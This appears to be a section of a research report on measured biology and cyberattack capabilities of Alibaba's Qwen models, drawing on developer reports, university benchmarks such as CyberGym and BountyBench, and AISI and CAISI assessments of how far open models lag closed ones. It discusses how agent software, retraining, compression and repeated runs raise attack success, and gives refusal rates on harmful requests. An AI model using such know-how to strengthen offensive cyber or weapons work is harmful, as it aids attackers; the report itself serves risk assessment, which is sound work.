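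Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, including Qwen 3.8 Max. Alibaba published that model's weights late on 12 August under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reported. It was Alibaba's first "Max" model that anyone could download. The cloud version runs on the same weights with some added features, so Reflection's scores for it are a good guide to the downloadable model.

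The main biology capability scores below are percentages of correct answers. World-Class Biology (WCB) is a SecureBio test of questions that only a few specialists could answer.

| Test | Qwen 3.8 Max | Beam | Highest score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 59.0 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 33.0 |
| WCB | 43.4 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 14.0 |
| HPCT | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) | 31.0 |
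| VCT, text questions only | Below 52 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 21.1 |

Qwen 3.8 Max came second on MBCT and WCB and was one point behind Beam on HPCT. It scored nearly twice the expert reference on HPCT and three times the reference on WCB. Beam did worse on two tests in which models used software tools to design DNA sequences, ranking eleventh of 13 on both.

Reflection also measured how often the models responded to harmful requests by refusing or by steering the user to something safe. About half the conversations were adversarial.

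| Subject of the harmful requests | Qwen 3.8 Max | Beam | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 61.1% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 63.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 73.8% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 75.3% |
| Cyberattack | 79.6% | 88.9% | 81.2% | 67.0% |

On SecureBio's own refusal test, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests, while Qwen 3.8 Max refused at most 35.9%. Alibaba's largest open model has more knowledge than most open models and refuses less often than the two American ones in the table.

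The company also ran a trial in which 20 participants without a scientific education spent five hours writing a plan to reconstruct a known pandemic virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

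Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group working without a model, so it can't establish that, though the many zeros suggest that beginners got little out of either model. The trial did not include Qwen. Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 had almost the same scores on MBCT and HPCT, but it would be rash to apply a result from ten people to a different model.

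To test cyberattack skills, Reflection used 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a security-testing company. The two strongest models each solved 31, and the others solved between 6 and 30. Beam beat the Western open models but not the leading open models, most of which are Chinese. Reflection does not single out Qwen in its discussion. Each model solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one model solved the expert-level challenge. In a separate assessment, Irregular found that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but could not plan and carry out a realistic operation.

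Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Under the Open Safety Framework, which Reflection applies, this rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats compared with similar open models. Reflection called Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline.

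Unlike OpenAI's High level, this threshold is relative to other available models. For cyberattacks, the framework rates a model Critical only if it makes a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with an already released open model or a frontier model lacking robust safeguards. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. If Alibaba released a model that could attack hardened systems, an equally capable model from Reflection could still fall below Critical.

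### What the comparisons imply about Qwen

Qwen3-Coder scored 38.5% on MBCT and 33.2% on HPCT in Meta's tests, about the level of experts. Qwen 3.8 Max, which Alibaba released 13 months later, scored 59% and 60% in Reflection's tests, almost double the expert level. Some of the rise reflects the choice of models, since Qwen3-Coder doesn't reason before it answers. Reflection also used a version of HPCT from July 2026, which may differ from Meta's.

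A developer that clears its own model by comparing it with Qwen has not shown that Qwen is safe. Only OpenAI linked its comparison to an absolute threshold, through o3, and its result covers a Qwen model from July 2025. Meta's and Reflection's findings would hold even if every model they compared had exceeded OpenAI's High level. Neither company included a closed model, so their results can't show how close Qwen 3.8 Max is to the models that Anthropic places at CB-1.

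All three developers also had an interest in the results, because they wanted to publish their models and a strong Qwen helps to justify a release. They chose the tests and the comparison models themselves. For Reflection, Qwen is also a commercial rival. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports the company's claim that Beam is closing in on Qwen3.8-Max in coding and agent work. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) adds that Reflection had held talks to raise money at a valuation of $25 billion, and that the release could help the American government promote alternatives to Chinese models.

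This interest affects capability scores and refusal rates differently. The developers are unlikely to have understated Qwen's capabilities on purpose, because a weaker Qwen would make their own models look like bigger additions. The capability scores may still be too low through lack of effort, since none of the three developers retrained a Qwen model. Refusal rates deserve more suspicion, because Reflection wrote the larger test itself and looks better when Qwen refuses less. In biology, though, Qwen also refused far less often than Beam in SecureBio's independent test.

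## University benchmarks of attack skill

Meta and Reflection tested Qwen's cyber capabilities with prepared exercises, such as capture-the-flag tasks and practice machines. University researchers have also tested Qwen models on flaws from real software. Two of their benchmarks, CyberGym and BountyBench, date from mid-2025 and include results for the open Qwen3-235B, which Shanghai AI Laboratory left out of its attack tests.

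### CyberGym: reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source software projects. Google's automated testing service found the flaws, and the projects' developers then fixed them. For each flaw, the agent gets a short written description and the source code from before the fix, and must produce a file that makes the program crash. The file counts only if it crashes the old version and not the fixed one, so a crash caused by another flaw earns nothing. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

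The researchers tested eleven models with the same agent software, OpenHands, and allowed up to 100 steps per task. They switched off reasoning wherever they could to save money. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest at 17.9%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 12% and GPT-4.1 at about 9%. Qwen3-235B scored lower than all three, but its exact score is shown only in a chart.

The researchers also turned on reasoning for a sample of 300 tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, the best result in the study, while Qwen3-235B improved only modestly. They capped Qwen's replies at 4,096 tokens in this mode, and this tight limit for a reasoning model may have lowered its score.

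Scores have risen sharply since then. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%, GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. According to Tencent (2026), Z.AI reported 68.7% for its open model GLM-5.1, three times the best score in the 2025 study. Qwen3-235B's result is therefore a poor guide to what Alibaba's current open models can do.

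Some of the rise may come from memorization. The flaws in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so models trained in 2026 may have seen all of them. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in results between flaws published before and after a model's training data ended, but they checked only four models from 2025, none of them Qwen models.

A high CyberGym score also does not show that a model can carry out an attack. A crash proves that an input can reach the flaw, but an intruder usually has to turn the crash into control of the program. The agent also gets a description of roughly where the flaw is, and GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws without that description. A newer benchmark by Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), *CyberGym-E2E*, covers more of the process by requiring agents to discover, demonstrate and repair flaws. It includes 920 flaws from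 139 projects.

### BountyBench: flaws with a cash value

*BountyBench* (2025) tests AI agents on 40 security flaws in 25 software systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for the report of each flaw, a rough measure of how much it matters. Agents face three tasks: finding a flaw without being told what it is (Detect), attacking a flaw they have been told about (Exploit) and repairing it (Patch). A repair counts only if it stops a known attack and the software still passes its checks. Agents get up to three attempts at each task.

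The first version of the study compared eight agents, none of which used a Qwen model. The final version added Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers ran both in their own simple agent software, which lets a model type commands on a Linux machine with security tools. The table shows success rates from the first version.

| Model | Agent software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
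| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Researchers' own | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3 | Researchers' own | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| o3 | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Researchers' own | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Researchers' own | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The summary of the final version gives only a range of scores for the models run in the researchers' own software, with no separate figure for Qwen. The range is 17.5% to 67.5% for Exploit and 25% to 60% for Patch. In the first version, the lowest scores were 37.5% and 35%. The best scores did not change between versions, so the new lows almost certainly belong to the two added models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick. If so, one of them successfully attacked only seven of the 40 flaws.

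The Stanford AIMS Lab's public record of results by task can't be used to measure success rates, because it evidently leaves out most failures. The Qwen agent ranks first in it with a perfect score, but six of the other nine agents also have perfect scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 91.7%, far above any of its published success rates. The record does show that Qwen3-235B solved at least one task.

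BountyBench is a better test than CyberGym of whether a model can exploit a flaw, because causing a crash is not enough to pass. In 2025 the agents were much weaker at finding flaws than at attacking known ones, and the best agent found five of the 40 flaws.

### Newer Qwen models on a single graphics card

The best evidence on whether Qwen has improved comes from the University of Alicante in Spain. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran open models from three generations, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, on ten CyberGym tasks. CyberGym's developers recommend these ten as a mix of tasks that leading agents usually solve and tasks they rarely solve.

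The models have between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. The researchers also ran compressed copies, which use less memory because they store each parameter with fewer bits. Every model tried each task three times, with up to two hours per run and no limit on the number of files it could submit. The agent could read and write files and type commands, but it had no internet access, Python or compiler. A run succeeded if the last file submitted passed CyberGym's usual check.

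The table divides the results into the six easier tasks (18 runs per model) and the four harder ones (12 runs).

| Model | Precision | Size of weights (GB) | Easier tasks, of 18 | Harder tasks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Full | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Full | 54 | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8-bit | 27 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4-bit | 14 | 17 | 2 |
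| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Full | 70 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8-bit | 35 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4-bit | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Full | 54 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Full | 70 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Full | 54 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8-bit | 27 | 13 | 8 |

The models succeeded in 211 of 360 runs, but that total overstates their skill. Two of the easier tasks, on which almost any file crashes the program, even an empty one, account for 68 of the successes. On the other eight tasks, the models succeeded in about half of their runs.

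Newer models did better on the harder tasks. At 27 billion parameters and full precision, Qwen3.5 succeeded in one of 12 runs, and Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 each succeeded in four, though seven of Qwen3.8's runs hit the two-hour limit. The 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8, which produces text almost twice as fast, succeeded in eight. Speed explains only part of the difference, because two of the four extra successes came well within the time limit. On the easier tasks, the 8-bit copy did worse, succeeding in 13 runs to the full version's 17. Even with so few runs, the improvement from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6 is fairly convincing, but the evidence for a further gain with Qwen3.8 is weak.

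The newer 27-billion-parameter models also worked longer on the harder tasks. A typical run took 72 actions with Qwen3.5, 166 with Qwen3.6 and 203 with Qwen3.8. An attacker running a downloaded copy has no two-hour limit, so the newest model's scores are lower bounds on what it could do.

Compression had little effect on Qwen3.5-27B's success rate. The 4-bit copy takes up 14 gigabytes and solved 19 of its 30 runs, against 18 for the full version. The researchers describe their hardware as a single consumer card, but it was a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The compressed copy would still fit on a good gaming card, with some room left for the text it is working on.

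García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the models understand the flaws and fail mainly at building the file. Almost every run, including the failures, named the right function early on, but CyberGym's descriptions often contain that information, so this is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Wang and colleagues note that the description for the task the Alicante group studied most closely, in the image program GraphicsMagick, gives both the function's name and the condition that triggers the flaw.

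Their evidence that the models struggle to build files is stronger. On the GraphicsMagick task, 13 of 36 runs never produced a file that the program recognised as the right format, and all 13 failed. One run submitted 243 different files that all had the same mistake. Across all tasks, about half of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first file. Each file after the second had about a 3% chance of working. Unlimited retries would therefore help an attacker less than one might expect, unless the agent also learned to check its own files.

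These results can't be compared directly with Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1%, because the ten tasks are not a random sample and the researchers ran no closed model on them. The study also covers only Alibaba's smaller open models. Qwen 3.8 Max, which Reflection tested, would probably do much better.

### How much the agent software contributes

The Alicante group used the same agent software for all three generations, so the improvement from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6 came from the models. None of these studies ran the same Qwen model in several kinds of agent software, so the software's effect on Qwen has to be estimated from other models.

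Tencent's result suggests that better software around a model can raise its score a lot. Its security team ran GLM-5.1 in a system of several cooperating agents and solved 84.0% of CyberGym tasks. Z.AI had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code. If the figures are comparable, the better software added about 15 points and brought an open model level with the best closed score on LLM Stats' list. The gain may be smaller, because Tencent was promoting its own product and different companies ran the two tests.

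BountyBench shows that the effect of the software a model runs in depends on the task. o3 rose from 35% to 90% on repairs when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI instead of the researchers' simple software, but only from 37.5% to 47.5% on attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at attacks in the simple software than in Claude Code. Claude Code and Codex CLI are built for writing and changing code, which is most of what a repair needs. Qwen3-235B ran only in the simple software, so its repair score probably understates its ability more than its attack score does.

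Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four kinds of agent software. The success rates were similar, but each kind solved different tasks. Together, the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, almost twice the best single result. Someone with an open Qwen model could do the same with little more than extra computing time, and a published score from one agent would not include that gain.

The software a model runs in also affects comparisons between open and closed models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, ran every open model in Claude Code but relied on developers' own figures for closed models it couldn't access. Developers can tune the software to their own model, so such comparisons tend to make open models look further behind than they are.

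### Qwen models retrained for security work

Several groups have retrained open models to improve at security tasks, which is legal and helps defenders test their own systems. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), for example, retrained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks, ranging from school to professional level.

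*Pen-Strategist* (2026) gives the clearest figures from before and after retraining, using Qwen3-14B. On CTFKnown, a set of capture-the-flag problems, the model's success rate rose from 72.4% to 85.7%, about two points below the rate of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. In a separate test on individual challenges, the original model succeeded five times and the retrained one 17 times, slightly more than GPT-5.

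The comparison with GPT-5 deserves caution. The CTFKnown problems must be far easier than CyBench's, since an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model solved 72% of them, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 17.5% of CyBench in Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. The lead over GPT-5 is also small, on a modest number of challenges. The result shows that retraining can bring out a good deal of skill that Qwen3-14B did not show as released, but it is not evidence that a small Qwen can match a leading closed model on real systems.

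Gains from retraining vary widely in other work. One model in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) improved by an average of 11.4 points across three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Wallace and colleagues think retraining barely helped gpt-oss on cyber tasks because it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. That would also explain why the older and smaller Qwen3-14B gained so much more. The newer Qwen models may have less to gain from retraining, though nobody in these studies retrained one.

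Training a model to write software does not have the same effect. *Cyber-Zero* found that agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and trained for software engineering performed poorly on security tasks. In CyberGym, three models specialised for fixing software bugs solved at most 2.0% of tasks. *Feyospace-v1* found that coding-oriented training made some newer models much worse at capture-the-flag tasks and others clearly better, depending on whether the training material taught security reasoning. Qwen4-Max's high score on a coding test is therefore weak evidence about its attack skill. The same finding supports Alibaba's decision to remove attack-related material from that model's training data.

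## Government institutes and the gap between open and closed models

University researchers mostly test Qwen with public benchmarks. Government institutes also have private tests, and they can run closed models with some of the safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have assessed several Chinese models. Neither has published a score for a Qwen model on cyberattack, biology or chemistry. They chose models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

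### The models the institutes chose

| Published | Institute | Models | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, adoption |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | General ability, cyber, refusals |
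| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Cyber |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Cyber |
| October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | Writing attack code |

CAISI has published one comparison that includes a Qwen model, and it concerns censorship. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how far Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and four other models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI may have run other Qwen tests without publishing the scores. The overall trend chart in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) draws on 35 models, and the document doesn't list them all.

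Japan's institute also picked a Z.AI model, GLM-5.3, and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

AISI says it selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead open models in cyber when it came out. Qwen would have been the obvious choice based on downloads. Its absence is weak evidence that AISI didn't expect an open Qwen model to lead, because Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max after the July assessments.

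### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two open models with closed ones in two kinds of test.

The narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with those of older models. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and eight suit experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

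The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The attack in the main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Closest closed models, narrow tasks | Gap | Result on "The Last Ones" | Gap |
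|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline gap of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the cyber range than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber capabilities. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

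AISI puts more trust in the narrow tasks because it has many more of them. When a model stalls on a range, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The small token allowance doesn't seem to have hidden differences between the models. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

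Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, but repeated runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Stronger open models appeared within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests the two institutes ran before Moonshot AI published the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone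 directs it to and gives it initial access.

They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The score depends on how far a model progresses from triggering a flaw to taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The leading closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

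GLM-5.3, which Z.AI launched in August, narrowed the gap again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

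The gap was wider on longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with different scenarios.

### How others measure the gap

Several groups have estimated the gap for AI in general and for cyber. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and compares the best open and closed scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same comparison using Epoch's cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of task a model can complete. The Decoder reported that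 Lyptus Research used a similar measure for cyberattack. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach earlier closed scores.

CAISI's method is the most explicit. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

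p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The lag is the time since American models were at the open model's level.

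| Estimate | Subject | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier edition | General | Leading models | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects, including cyber | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
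| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Leading models | 4.4 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | Leading models | 5.7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (93 days) |

CAISI based its two figures for GLM-5.2 on the release dates of the closed models it considers equivalent, GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber.

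The choice of tests accounts for part of the spread. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched closed models that were two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, found a lag of eight months. Alibaba's claims about its Qwen models warrant the same caution until someone checks them with private tests.

Statistical bias can also make the gap look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score is likely to have been somewhat lucky. Benchmark operators typically test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

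In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, a technology executive said that a ten-month gap had shrunk to four months and would soon disappear. Those figures are the top of AISI's 2025 range and the bottom of its 2026 range. The midpoints fell less, from 8 months to 5.5.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. News coverage can blur this distinction. For example, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the cyber gap and then warns about cyber and biological capabilities together.

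The institutes have published much less on open models in these fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail. CAISI did not record whether the answers were correct, so the test measured refusals rather than capability. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test and much more often than the American ones.

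AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the capability of leading models as a group. These models first matched AISI's baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. AISI doesn't use these results to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones.

The gap between open and closed models in cyber is a poor guide to the gap in biology, because developers can treat the two subjects differently. OpenAI, for example, filtered biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. Concordia AI's 2025 averages also suggest that the gaps differ, since open models trailed notably only in biology.

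### From a gap to a date

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability in February 2026. Adding AISI's 4-to-7-month gap between open and closed models suggests that the leading open models reached the same level between June and September.

AISI's results directly support the early end of that window, because GLM-5.2 came out in June and performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks. It did worse on the long attack, but Kimi K3 got further in July, and NIST rated GLM-5.3 above every earlier open model. Barry's longer estimate also fits the window, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch is January or February, about when GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. At least one open model had therefore probably caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber capabilities by September 2026.

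The High rating was a precaution, however. A developer following OpenAI's rules would have reason to treat an open model with the same skills as High too, but the match doesn't prove that the model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

For the higher Critical level, the rating is firmer but the gap is less reliable. OpenAI believed in September 2026 that Astra met the definition, and adding the same gap to that date gives January to April 2027 for open models. AISI says its gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. GLM-5.3's result in Anthropic's tests suggests that open models can sometimes follow such a jump quickly, though its good score was for writing exploits, and Astra could do much more than that.

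Chinese developers may also choose not to match the cyber capabilities of closed models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the attack skills of recent models. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts only 93 days behind in general ability, is one of the models with reduced attack skills, so the general gap could keep shrinking while the cyber gap grows.

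### Where Qwen fits

All the dates above refer to the best open model, and none of the institutes has named a Qwen model as the best. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release in June, when it had only just caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex. The open Qwen models available then were therefore probably weaker than GLM-5.2 and had not yet caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex.

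Qwen 3.8 Max is the main candidate for the next most capable open model in cyber after GLM-5.3. NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model in cyber to date, which places Qwen 3.8 Max lower because its weights were already public. The size of the difference is unknown without a published Qwen score. Qwen 3.8 Max's strong biology scores in Reflection's tests are some evidence that it doesn't trail far in general, but Reflection did not single out its result on the cyber challenges.

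CyBench results for Qwen3-Coder, an older Qwen model, show how much a missing government test matters. CAISI measured OpenAI's gpt-oss at 49.5% on the benchmark, while Meta measured gpt-oss-120b at 27.5% and Qwen3-Coder slightly lower. The two setups may have differed in more than elicitation, but if CAISI had tested Qwen3-Coder, it might well have recorded a much higher score than Meta did.

If Qwen's open models were three months behind the leading open ones, the window for reaching GPT-5.3-Codex's level would move to between September and December 2026. But Alibaba's open models advance only when it releases a more capable one, and its next flagship after Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen4-Max, is closed. Either Qwen 3.8 Max had already reached that level in August, or Alibaba's open models will reach it with a later release.

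Most people who run Qwen themselves use much smaller models, which trail further behind. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more processors in the setup Mozilla lists. Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is also too large to run on an ordinary computer.

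## From test scores to thresholds

The table below lists the newest Qwen model in each outside assessment and where it fell, if the assessor drew a line.

| Assessor | Newest Qwen model tested | Open weights? | Areas covered | Line drawn | Where Qwen fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Yellow lines on benchmark scores | Past both knowledge lines, short of the troubleshooting and cyber lines |
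| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Qwen3-Max | No | Cyber | Yellow line of 2025, set on an easier version of the test | Well short |
| Concordia AI, up to August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | A "key threshold" | Unclear |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | "Qwen3 Thinking" | Yes | Biology | High, for its own models | Not rated |
| Meta, May 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Yes | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Risk levels, for its own model | Not rated |
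| Reflection, November 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Yes | Biology, cyber, refusals | Levels relative to other open models | Not rated |
| University groups, 2025 to 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Cyber | None | n/a |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B | Yes | Censorship only | None | n/a |

Only Shanghai AI Laboratory has published fixed thresholds together with scores for named Qwen models. The placements in the first row come from applying its formulas to those scores. The newest open Qwen model placed this way is Qwen3-32B, from April 2025. Alibaba's most capable open model, Qwen 3.8 Max, appears only in Reflection's comparison.

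### Chinese and Western lines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define their lowest biological threshold by what a person could do with the model's help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body founded by large AI developers, describes this "non-expert uplift" test as an emerging consensus. Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its yellow lines on how a model answers test questions. A model reaches the laboratory's troubleshooting line when it finds mistakes in laboratory protocols as often as specialists do. The score doesn't measure whether a beginner could describe the problem well, notice when the advice is wrong and carry out the fix by hand, so a model past a yellow line may or may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

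In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded both of the laboratory's knowledge thresholds, but OpenAI had released it without treating it as High capability in biology. ChatGPT agent, released that month, was the first model OpenAI treated that way.

The cyber thresholds don't match either. On CyBench, gpt-oss scored above the laboratory's 40% yellow line in CAISI's test but well below it in Meta's, so whether a model crosses the line can depend on who runs the test. The yellow line also seems easier to cross than OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI placed o3 below High and even a retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on cyber tasks.

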